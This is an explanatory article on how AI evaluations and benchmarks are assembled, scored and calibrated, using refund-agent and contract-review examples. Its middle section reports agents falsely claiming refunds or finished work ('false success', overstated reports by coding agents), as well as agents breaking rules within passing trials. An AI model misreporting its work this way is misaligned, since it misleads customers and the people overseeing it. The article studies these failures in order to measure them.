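# How AI benchmarks are assembled from individual evals, and why people write their own

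## What an eval, a suite and a benchmark are

An eval, short for evaluation, is a test for an AI system. Its writer supplies an input and a rule for scoring the output. Software feeds the input to the system, records the output and applies the rule. A benchmark is a named collection of these tests with a fixed procedure and a published scoring method, and people use it to compare systems. When a company releases a new language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text), the announcement usually includes a table of benchmark scores. Each score summarizes the results of dozens, hundreds or thousands of small tests.

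Most evals for earlier language models consisted of a question, an answer and a check of the answer. Models now also run as agents, which call tools such as a database or a command line and act over many steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how evals have grown longer to match. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 200 new benchmarks for agents since 2024.

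### The parts of an eval

An online shop might want to know whether its AI customer-support agent can handle a message from a customer who says a $60 lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back.

The input is the customer's request and the rules the agent works under, such as allowing refunds within 30 days and sending anything above $100 to a human. Since a support conversation goes back and forth, a second language model often plays the customer, working from a brief that the agent never sees. The environment is a copy of the shop's systems, with invented customers and orders and the tools for reading and changing their records.

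A trial is one attempt at the task. Each trial starts from a clean copy of the environment, because a refund left over from the previous attempt could otherwise count as a pass. The transcript is the full record of the trial, including every message, tool call and tool result. The final state is what the database contains when the conversation stops.

The grader scores the trial, and may be code, a model or a person. Here a short program is enough. It checks that the refunds table contains one $60 refund, for the right order and to the card used for the purchase, and that nothing else has changed. The trial scores 1 if all of this is true and 0 otherwise. Models can behave differently on each attempt, so evaluators usually run several trials. If a model passes four out of five, its score on this task is 0.8.

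Other people divide the same object into slightly different parts. The documentation for vitals, a tidyverse package for writing evals in the programming language R, lists a dataset (the inputs and target answers), a solver (the product under test) and a scorer. Harbor, the software library that Shi and colleagues build on, defines a task by its instruction, environment, tests and solution (a worked answer).

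A published task shows how exact the scoring rule can be. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and wrote 115 tasks for it, plus another 50 for a simulated airline. In one shop task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's rules allow only one of the two, and her brief tells her to prefer whichever saves more money. So exactly one ending is correct, a return of the bottle with the money going to one particular credit card. A program compares the final database with that ending. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two possible savings she asks about. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the score is their product:

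r = r_action × r_output

Failing either check therefore fails the task, while the conversation in between can take any course.

### A refund in the message and a refund in the database

Suppose the support agent tries to refund the $60 to a card that is not on the customer's profile. The payment tool returns an error, as the tools in τ-bench do in this situation, and the database doesn't change. The agent may still tell the customer "I've refunded the $60 to your card," which the customer can't check until the bank statement arrives. A grader that reads only this closing message gives the trial a 1, while a grader that queries the refunds table finds no refund and gives it a 0.

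Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success, and gives the example of an airline agent that reports a $686 refund that isn't in the database. Advani took 9,876 recorded conversations from the leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message. False success made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, or about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. Sorting by wording is crude, and a fifth of the failures fitted neither category, but a hand check of 200 cases agreed with it 91.5% of the time.

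In the telecom tasks, the share was only 3% of failures. This may be because the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, though Advani notes that a single such domain cannot establish the cause.

Asking the customer afterwards does not catch the problem either. In a retail trial that *GAUGE* (2026) reproduces, a simulated customer wanted every pending t-shirt order changed, and the agent reported that both modifications had gone through. The customer left satisfied, and a human panel rated the conversation 5.5 out of 7. Twelve of the agent's thirteen tool calls were correct, but the trial scored 0 because one pending order had never been changed.

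This also happens outside customer service. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims, or 69.3% of the total, as overstated task success. In one case, a coding agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong copy of the project.

A correct final database does not show that the agent followed the rules. An agent might issue the correct $60 refund without first verifying who is asking. Yao and colleagues pointed out that, under their own scoring rule, an agent that skips the customer's confirmation can still end with the right database. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports rule-breaking or misinformation in 27% to 78% of the recorded successes in τ-bench trials of three models, depending on the model and domain. The exact figures depend on how accurately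 a language model read the transcripts, but even 27% is a large share of passes that a real shop might not want.

A task can have several graders for this reason. Anthropic's guide gives a refund task as an example. One check tests whether the database shows a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another requires calls to the tools that verify identity, issue a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. A third limits the transcript to ten turns, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly.

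### From one task to an index

People use the word "eval" for things of very different sizes. Anthropic's guide defines an eval as a test with an input and grading logic, but later uses "this eval" for the whole of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), defines an evaluation as a set of tasks. It notes in a footnote that others call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. NIST, the US standards agency, has not settled its vocabulary either. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked the public in January 2026 which terms the field should standardise, and its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) asked in August for comments on the definitions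 of "testing" and "evaluation".

From here on, the words have these meanings. Where "eval" could mean one case or many, "task" is the word for the single case.

| Level | Meaning | In the support example |
|---|---|---|
| Task (or item) | One test case with a defined input and criteria for success | The broken lamp |
| Eval | A test consisting of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs | Thirty refund requests and one rule for checking the database |
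| Evaluation suite | Tasks or evals that someone runs together for one purpose | Refunds, cancellations and escalations |
| Benchmark | A suite with a name, a fixed procedure and a published way of scoring, for comparing systems | τ-bench |
| Composite index | A single number that combines several benchmarks | An index with a business-software benchmark among its parts |

A single task can count for very little in a combined score. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents in simulated business software across six areas, including customer support, and grades only whether the right data ended up in the right systems. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs 657 unpublished tasks from this benchmark. The result makes up 5% of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks in version 5.0.1, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On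 the index's 100-point scale, one task is worth less than 0.008 of a point. If support tasks were a sixth of the 657, a model that failed all of them would lose at most about 0.8 of a point. A shop owner cannot tell from the index how well a model handles refunds, and it was never meant to show that.

The parts of an index also change. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) still included a banking test from τ³-bench, the latest τ-bench, but version 5.0.1 of the index no longer includes it. Harbor's *tau3-bench* page lists 375 τ³-bench tasks in four domains (airline, retail, telecom and banking), so a benchmark can contain several suites, each with its own score.

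### What a score belongs to

A result such as "Model X scored 80%" depends on the prompt and the scaffold as well as the model. A model cannot look up an order without a scaffold, the software around it that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The scaffold also controls how the tools appear to the model, what stays in its working memory, and what happens after an error. If the shop adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to look up each refund after issuing it, the score may rise even though the model hasn't changed.

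A separate program, the evaluation harness, runs the tasks, records the trials, applies the graders and adds up the results. Many papers also use "harness" for the scaffold, which causes a lot of confusion. The evaluation harness has its own settings, such as time limits. Such choices affect scores even on question-and-answer tests. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports tests in which the same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. For agents, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that the research group upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model may process) in February 2026, and that measured performance improved significantly.

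Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold contributes to a score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often affects the score more than the model does. On SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another when run in the same scaffold. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when run in a different scaffold.

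Shi and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Across 54 benchmarks, the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds. But their eight models ranged from small and cheap to the best then available, which widens the spread between models, so the result does not refute a claim about close competitors.

Liu and Han (2026) tested this more directly in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, running seven models in three scaffolds and also rerunning the same combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the scaffold changed the result of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Many published scaffold gains come from single runs, so some are probably noise. But a few effects were large and went in opposite directions. The OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, and 14 points above one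 of them with another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) also found that the best scaffold for most models changed from benchmark to benchmark, and that OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, never gave GPT its highest score.

The claim that scaffolds generally matter more than models looks overstated on this evidence. But nobody can know in advance which pairing will be the exception, so a score should come with the names of both the model and the scaffold. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, lists both, and its top entry is "GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex)", at 34.4%. In its guide, the International Network also asks evaluators to record details such as the model version, the company serving the model, the prompt templates and the exact version of the evaluation code.

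### Capability evals and regression evals

The same tasks can serve two purposes, and a good pass rate for one is a bad pass rate for the other. A capability eval, in Anthropic's usage, asks what an agent can do well, and should start with a low pass rate so that there is something to improve. A regression eval asks whether the agent still handles everything it used to, and should pass nearly 100% of the time. (The International Network uses "capability evaluation" more broadly, for any test of what a model is able to do.)

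For the shop, a capability eval might consist of 20 difficult refunds, such as two orders paid for with three cards, an item already refunded in part, or an item a day past the deadline. Passing 3 of the 20 is a reasonable start, and the developers can read the other 17 transcripts to see what to work on. The simple broken lamp task belongs in the regression eval. If the agent has passed 20 tasks like it for months and passes only 18 after someone edits the prompt, the edit has probably broken something.

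Averaging the two would hide this. The agent passes 23 of 40 tasks before the edit. If the edit also fixes two of the awkward refunds, the agent still passes 23 of 40, even though the shop now fails customers it served properly last week.

Tasks move from one use to the other as agents improve, which Anthropic calls graduating. The τ-bench domains are partway through this move. In 2024 GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that by 2026 leading models routinely passed more than 80% in both on the first try, while the best of them passed only 25.5% in a new banking domain in March. An 80% pass rate is still too low for a regression eval, but it leaves much less room for improvement. Shi and colleagues found 13 of 54 public benchmarks largely saturated, meaning that the best models scored above 90% and the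 results hardly distinguished them any more.

### Who uses the scores

Developers use evals most often. They run them to decide whether to release a new prompt or switch to a new model. According to Anthropic, deciding whether to switch takes days for a team with evals and weeks for a team without. Many developers also keep a personal suite, a set of evals drawn from their own work that they use to make their own decisions.

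Buyers mostly see other people's results. NIST lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the readers of evaluation reports. For them, a public score is a reasonable guide to which models to try first, as the tidyverse documentation puts it, but a poor measure of how a particular product will perform. The shop is buying a refund agent, and the public score usually comes from testing the same model in a different scaffold on different work.

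Researchers use scores to compare methods and track progress, but they often find the transcripts more useful. For example, Advani could study false success without running new trials of the τ²-bench agents because the conversations were already published on the leaderboard.

Regulators also want scores as evidence. According to the International Network's guide, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For the refund agent, this means that the result must come from the agent's behaviour rather than a fault in the test, that it must hold for real customers as well as simulated ones, and that someone else must be able to rerun the test and get the same result.

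## Deciding what to measure and writing the tasks

Refund handling is fairly easy to test because the shop has written rules and a database that shows what happened. Most of what people want from an AI system is vaguer. A company may want a model that is "good at contracts", but someone still has to decide what to put in a task and what counts as a pass.

Psychologists faced the same problem with intelligence and extraversion, which nobody can observe directly. They call such an ability or trait a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it claims to. A test can lack construct validity even if every answer in its key is correct. NIST gives the example of claims about a model's mathematical reasoning that are based on its accuracy on maths problems.

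How much this matters depends on the claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They think it reasonable to conclude that the model can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, since the techniques overlap. It is a much bigger leap to conclude that the model reasons like a human expert, because reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, and Olympiad problems reveal little about either. They advise keeping the imperfect test and narrowing the claim, since nobody can build a new test for every claim.

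### Starting from the decision

The construct should come from the decision that the score will inform. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) work through the case of a publicly owned rail operator considering an AI tool to rank job applicants. Its managers ask whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, and whether staff will come to rely on it too much. Holmes and colleagues turn these questions into two constructs, productivity and over-reliance, and then look for observable signs of each. A benchmark of ranking accuracy would measure neither. To detect over-reliance, someone has to watch recruiters work, because the model's output doesn't show whether they simply take the names at the top of the list, as they may when they are in a hurry.

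For the contracts example, suppose a company signs about ten supplier contracts a month and its only lawyer reads every page. The company wants to decide whether a model can do the first reading, so that the lawyer checks only what it flags. For this decision, missing a bad clause is a worse mistake than raising a false alarm. The lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but nobody may read a missed clause until there is a dispute.

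### Turning "good at contracts" into tasks

Social scientists have a procedure for this, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend it for AI. It starts with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by "good at contracts". The next step narrows this to an explicit definition, with a list of things to observe (the indicators) and a rule for combining them. People write the tasks, grader instructions and scoring code only after that. This order lets the company's lawyer argue about the definition without reading any code.

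"Good at contracts" could cover extracting dates and prices, spotting risky clauses, marking up changes, drafting and negotiating. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports that its model for Japanese law scored 0.829 on drafting contracts and 0.240 on reviewing them. The two scores aren't on the same scale, since drafting is scored by how many of the agreed terms the draft implements, and reviewing by how many points on a checklist the review raises. Even so, the model implemented most of the agreed terms when drafting and missed about three quarters of the checklist points when reviewing. All the open models in the comparison scored between 0.17 and 0.27 on review, while Anthropic's Opus scored 0.475.

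LawNext's *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025) describes an older study in which lawyers beat the AI tools at redlining (marking up changes to a contract), while the tools beat the lawyers at extracting data. An average over both tasks would have hidden this difference.

The company only needs the model to review contracts. A usable definition might read: "Given a supplier contract in English of up to 40 pages and the company's list of 12 required terms, the system reports every clause that conflicts with the list and every required term that is missing, quotes any conflicting text, and reports nothing else." This leaves out drafting, negotiation, contracts in other languages, and whether a court would enforce a clause. The company should write down these exclusions too, because someone will eventually cite the score as evidence that the model is good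 at contracts in general.

The definition has parts, and each part suggests tasks:

| Part | Example of a task | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Find a conflict | The contract caps the supplier's liability at three months' fees, and the company requires twelve | The report quotes the cap and names the required term |
| Notice an omission | The contract has no clause on returning the company's data | The report lists the missing term |
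| Connect distant passages | The renewal clause gives 30 days' notice, but a schedule on page 31 changes it to 90, and the company requires 30 | The report quotes the schedule |
| Leave acceptable text alone | The contract meets all 12 requirements | The report lists no problems |

The people who do the work are a good source for such a list. One of the four lawyers interviewed for *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) described comparing each sentence of an answer with the contract, then searching the contract for keywords in case the answer had missed something, and finally scrolling through the whole document. A test writer who had never reviewed a contract might think only of the first step and so fail to test for omissions.

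The list can also grow too long. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), a study of clause drafting, uses 22 categories of clause and 34 ways a clause can fail. Covering every combination would take 748 tasks, or 2,244 if each were repeated for the study's three kinds of customer. A company with one lawyer has to choose the few failures that would harm it most and write tasks for those.

### Where the tasks come from

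Any set of tasks is a sample of those the definition allows. Wallach and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to name the population they care about and say how they sample from it. Every common source leaves out some kinds of tasks.

Existing exams come with answer keys and often with human scores to compare against, but they were written for people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American maths competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Exams also rarely repeat a question in several wordings, although small changes of wording can cause a model to answer incorrectly.

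Tasks taken from records of real work are more realistic. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a solution has to make the failing tests pass without breaking others. This favours well-known public projects, a single programming language, and problems that an automated test can check. The contract company could use last year's contracts along with its lawyer's comments. But a problem clause the lawyer missed would look acceptable in the answer key, so someone else would have to reread the contracts first.

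Experts can write questions specifically for a benchmark, but this takes a lot of time. For *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, 39 legal experts wrote questions and reference answers. Each item took about three hours, so 50 tasks would take 150 hours at that rate. The experts worked partly from published court judgments, which overrepresent disputes that went to court, since most contracts never end up there. Experts may also prefer to write about interesting points of law rather than the dull ones they usually deal with.

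Open calls for submissions bring in more varied tasks than a single team could think of. BIG-bench, which invites researchers to contribute tasks, had more than 200 when Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) described it in *ECBD*. But the collection reflects whatever interested the contributors, so the average score across its tasks doesn't correspond to performance on any particular population of work.

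Generated tasks take little effort to produce, and their answers can be known in advance. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) altered more than 7,500 real contracts to introduce ten types of contradiction. Because the contradictions were planted, the answer key doesn't depend on a lawyer finding them. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and a model that does well on those ten types could still miss others.

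Language models now write many tasks themselves. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks and similar resources. The share with some model-generated material rose from 15.6% in 2022 to about half in 2024 and has stayed there since. Most benchmarks mix sources, and 79.0% of the papers from January to August 2026 still used human-written or real-world material. (A language model assigned these labels, and Wang did not measure how accurate they were.)

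Wang worries that researchers may favour tasks that models can easily generate and judge. A model that writes the contracts, reviews them and grades the reviews might overlook the same kind of clause all three times. *EvalBuilder* (2026) gives AI agents 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a program to grade them, with model scores on an existing benchmark as the target. Agents that hit this target would produce a cheaper substitute for the old benchmark, but they would also copy any faults in its construct.

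User logs show what people ask and how they phrase it. Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, took 708 question-answering items for its *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) from its own chat product. However, logs come only from people who already use a product, and these people tend to ask for what they think it can do. Logs may also contain private information. Complaints are an even narrower sample. Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, though it also recommends that teams start their own evals from past failures.

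The company would probably do best with a mixture. It could draw 30 of last year's contracts at random, with a minimum number of each type, and have a second lawyer reread them. If some required terms never came up, it could plant a few conflicts to cover them.

### Rules for a sound task

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently agree on whether an answer passes. Otherwise the score depends partly on which expert wrote the answer key. "Report any unreasonable limit on liability" doesn't meet this standard, because one lawyer may accept a cap of six months' fees and another may not. Rewording the task as "Report any cap below twelve months' fees" fixes the problem, because both lawyers would then agree that the six-month cap should be reported.

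This rule is hard to apply to some of the most valuable professional work. *PLawBench* found that legal questions often have no single correct answer, so it gave priority to sound analysis. Sometimes a narrower check can make the task usable. Two lawyers who disagree about whether to sign may still agree on whether a memo mentions the cap and explains what it would cost. If experts still disagree, Bean and colleagues recommend a metric that reflects the spread of opinion rather than one that treats a single view as correct.

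A task should also state everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench found that a task might ask an agent to write a script without naming a file path, while the tests looked for it at one particular path. An agent could write a working script and still fail because it saved the script in another sensible place. Adding the path to the instructions fixes this. Instructions can state what the grader checks without giving away the answer. For a contract, they would list the 12 required terms and the format of the report, and leave the model to find out which ones the contract breaks.

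Even a clearly stated format can distort a score. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of a model that may appear incapable of many other tasks because it is bad at producing JSON, a structured text format that many benchmarks require. They suggest a separate baseline that tests only the formatting. The contract company could ask the model to put a finished list of problems into the required format and see how often it gets the format wrong.

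Each task also needs a reference solution, a known answer that passes all the graders. Writing one shows that the task is possible and that the graders accept correct work. It might reveal, for instance, that page 31 is missing from the uploaded contract, or that the grader rejects a quotation because of a line break. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails every one of many trials on a task, the task is more often broken than too hard. In a set of 40 tasks, one impossible task limits the score to 97.5%. Audits have also found errors in the reference answers of well-known benchmarks.

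Finally, the set needs cases where the model should not act. When Anthropic built evals for web search in Claude, it wanted the model to search when necessary and otherwise answer from what it already knew. Testing only questions that need a search could have produced a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included both questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right still took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval.

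Contract review has the same problem. Forty contracts with 12 required terms each give 480 things to check. A model that flags all 480 gets full marks if the score counts only the real conflicts it catches, but the lawyer would still have to read everything. *ContractEval* (2025), which asks models to find particular types of clause in commercial contracts, includes questions whose correct answer is "no related clause".

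### Evidence-centered benchmark design

A set of tasks can follow all these rules and still measure the wrong construct. To avoid this, educational testers use evidence-centered design, which Liu and colleagues adapted for AI benchmarks in 2024. Designers first state which systems they want to test, who will use the results, and how those people should interpret them.

The designers then make five sets of decisions, called modules. The capability module defines the abilities to measure. The content module is the pool of available tasks, and the assembly module determines which of them the benchmark uses. The adaptation module covers how the model receives a task, including the prompt and any worked examples in it. The evidence module covers how to score each response and combine the scores.

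In every module, designers have to describe their choice, justify it and support it with evidence. For example, they might say that they use last year's contracts, justify this by saying that next year's will be similar, and support that claim by comparing last year's contracts with those that have arrived since January. Liu and colleagues found that designers often stopped after describing their choice.

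They applied a 20-question worksheet to three well-known benchmarks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that real users asked. SuperGLUE combines eight existing datasets to test general language understanding, and HELM, a broader benchmark, started with 15 datasets. All three papers were vague about who should use the results and how. The SuperGLUE paper didn't explain how its test of causal reasoning contributes to general language understanding. HELM used at most 1,000 items from each dataset, but the paper didn't describe how its designers picked them. When the papers justified their metrics, they often said only that the metrics were standard or that earlier work had used them.

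HELM, for example, reused BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things. BoolQ's questions weren't designed to bring out bias, and Liu and colleagues found no argument that they would. HELM's bias metric counts the words in a model's output related to different demographic groups and compares the counts with equal representation. The HELM paper didn't explain why equal representation was the right standard.

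The analysis used only the papers that introduced each benchmark, so some of the missing reasons may be on a website or in the code. Three examples also can't show how common these problems are.

### The review of 445 benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues looked at many more benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, from 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out most of those. That left 522 for 29 human experts, who kept 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

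Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. The raw counts in the appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, would put the contested share slightly above half.

Many papers also used convenience sampling, which means taking tasks from whatever data is easy to get. It was the only method in 12.3% of papers and one of several in another 27.0%. By contrast, 17.1% drew at least some tasks at random from a defined set. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other 84% had little help in judging whether a difference between models was due to chance.

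These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging whether a definition is contested leaves a lot of room for opinion. It is easier to check whether a paper contains a statistical test, so that finding is probably more reliable.

The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Wang found that 28.3% of benchmark papers from January to August 2026 tested agents, up from 9.0% in the same months of 2024. The review can't show whether the newer benchmarks are any better.

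Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths word problems. One recommendation concerns contamination, which happens when test questions or close variants end up in a model's training data.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | It clearly describes grade-school problems with basic arithmetic, but doesn't separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
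| Measure only that | Arithmetic slips also cost marks; the designers gave their own model a calculator but didn't build one into the benchmark |
| Use representative tasks | The question writers worked from varied prompts, but the set has no reworded versions of the same question |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The questions were new, so this doesn't apply |
| Prepare for contamination | It has no secret reserve of questions, and models later did worse on new questions of the same kind |
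| Use statistics to compare models | The paper reports repeated runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | The paper has no error analysis, though later researchers did one |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | The paper compares the set with other maths datasets, but says little about how maths problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths. Their main reservation is that some people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

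## Choosing and calibrating the graders

The contract company now has 40 contracts, a list of 12 required terms and an answer key. It still has to decide who or what will compare the model's reports with the key. A program can do part of this job, a language model can do more, and the company's lawyer can do all of it, but slowly.

### Code, language models and people

Code works well for grading anything with an exact answer. A program can check whether a report names the right required term, whether each quotation appears in the contract, and whether the report on an acceptable contract is empty. For other tasks, it can run software tests, query a database or count the turns in a conversation. Grading with code costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. The most common mistake is failing a good answer because it comes in an unexpected form. If the answer key has "three months'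 fees" and the report has "one quarter's charges", a program that compares the text will mark the report wrong.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads an answer, usually along with a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a verdict. It can recognise that "one quarter's charges" is correct and assess whether an explanation is clear. It is also cheap. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, paid about $0.001 per comparison of two answers with one judge and $0.015 with another. Even at the higher price, grading 40 reports would cost 60 cents. But a judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, and it may favour answers for reasons unrelated to quality, such as formatting.

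Human experts can assess everything a judge can, and they notice problems that nobody thought to put in the rubric. But if the lawyer needs ten minutes per report, grading 40 reports takes nearly seven hours, and the lawyer has to start again for every new model or prompt.

Human verdicts are also less consistent than one might expect. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a software project) to review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted about 68% of the changes. The normal rate may be higher, because the changes were old and the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks.

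Anthropic recommends code where possible, LLM judges where necessary, and people mainly to check the other two. This is sensible, but the International Network warns that evaluators who automate grading tend to end up measuring whatever a machine can easily score. The contract company could check whether the reports quote the right clauses but not whether the lawyer can understand them.

### Combining several checks into one score

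Most tasks have more than one check, so the company also needs a rule for combining their results. Suppose a contract has four problems and the model reports three. An all-or-nothing rule gives it 0, and partial credit gives it 0.75.

The choice depends on what the score is for. If the lawyer will read only the flagged clauses, a missed one could be expensive, so the all-or-nothing score better reflects what the company cares about. Partial credit is more useful while someone is still improving the system. A new prompt might raise the typical report from one problem found to three, but the all-or-nothing score would stay at zero. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, even though neither customer gets a refund. It makes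 sense to record both scores.

Weighted scoring gives each check a number of points and sets a pass mark. Small successes can then make up for a serious failure. For example, a refund task might give 40 points for the refund itself, 30 for verifying the customer, 20 for a clear explanation and 10 for a polite tone. If the pass mark is 60, an agent would pass by doing everything except issuing the refund.

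A hybrid rule avoids this by making some checks compulsory:

score = 0 if any compulsory check fails; otherwise, points earned ÷ points available

If the refund and the identity check are both required, the polite agent that issues no refund scores 0, while an agent that issues it properly but explains it badly scores 0.8.

### Grading the result or the steps

Anthropic found it too rigid to check that an agent followed particular steps, such as calling certain tools in a certain order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't think of. For example, if a grader requires the agent to look up the customer and then the order, an agent that starts from the order number would fail, even if it refunded the right amount to the right card.

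When a model reviews a contract, the order in which it reads the pages doesn't matter. But some steps matter in themselves, such as the shop's identity check, and a grader has to look for those in the transcript.

Grading the result can also be too narrow if the designers imagined only one good result. In a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the task as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer.

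### Calibrating an LLM judge

Before the company relies on a judge, it needs to know how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge will decide whether a report explains a conflict correctly. The lawyer first labels a sample of explanations as good or bad, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should resemble the answers the judge will grade later, but it also needs plenty of bad ones, because a handful is too few to estimate how often the judge passes bad answers.

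The company then runs the judge on the same explanations and works out two rates:

- the share of good answers that the judge passes, called its sensitivity
- the share of bad answers that the judge passes, which is 1 minus its specificity

Next, someone reads the cases where the judge and the lawyer disagree. The judge might pass explanations that cite the right clause but get the notice period wrong. That person could then add a rule to the rubric that any explanation with a wrong amount, date or party fails. Anthropic also suggests using a separate judge for each quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information. Some disagreements will be the lawyer's mistakes, and those labels need correcting.

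The last step is to test the revised judge on fresh labels. The rubric now contains fixes for the judge's mistakes on the first sample, so its results on that sample will look too good. The International Network applies the same rule to people who tune the prompts of the model under test, and calls breaking it one of the most common and consequential mistakes. With 200 labelled explanations, the company could use 100 to revise the rubric and keep the other 100 for the final check. If it later changes the rubric or the judge, it has to measure the rates again.

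### How a judge's mistakes change the score

If a judge passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and a model gives 100 answers of which 60 are good, the judge passes 57 of the good answers and 8 of the 40 bad ones. The model's measured score is then 65%, but its true score is 60%.

Suppose a second model gives 70 good answers and 30 bad ones. On average, the judge passes 66.5 of the good answers and 6 of the bad ones, for a score of 72.5%. The true gap between the models is 10 points, but the measured gap is 7.5. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's two pass rates, here 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

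The judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out for a model with 80% good answers. Above that, the reported score is too low, so a model with 90% good answers would get 87.5%.

If the two rates are known, anyone can undo the distortion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Write θ for the true share of good answers, p for the share the judge passes, q₁ for its sensitivity and q₀ for its specificity. The judge passes some good answers and some bad ones:

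p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.80, so the corrected score is (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

In practice the two rates are estimates from a limited number of labels, so the corrected score is uncertain too. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way in this example, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. If the lawyer had instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers and skipped the judge, the margin would have been about 7 points.

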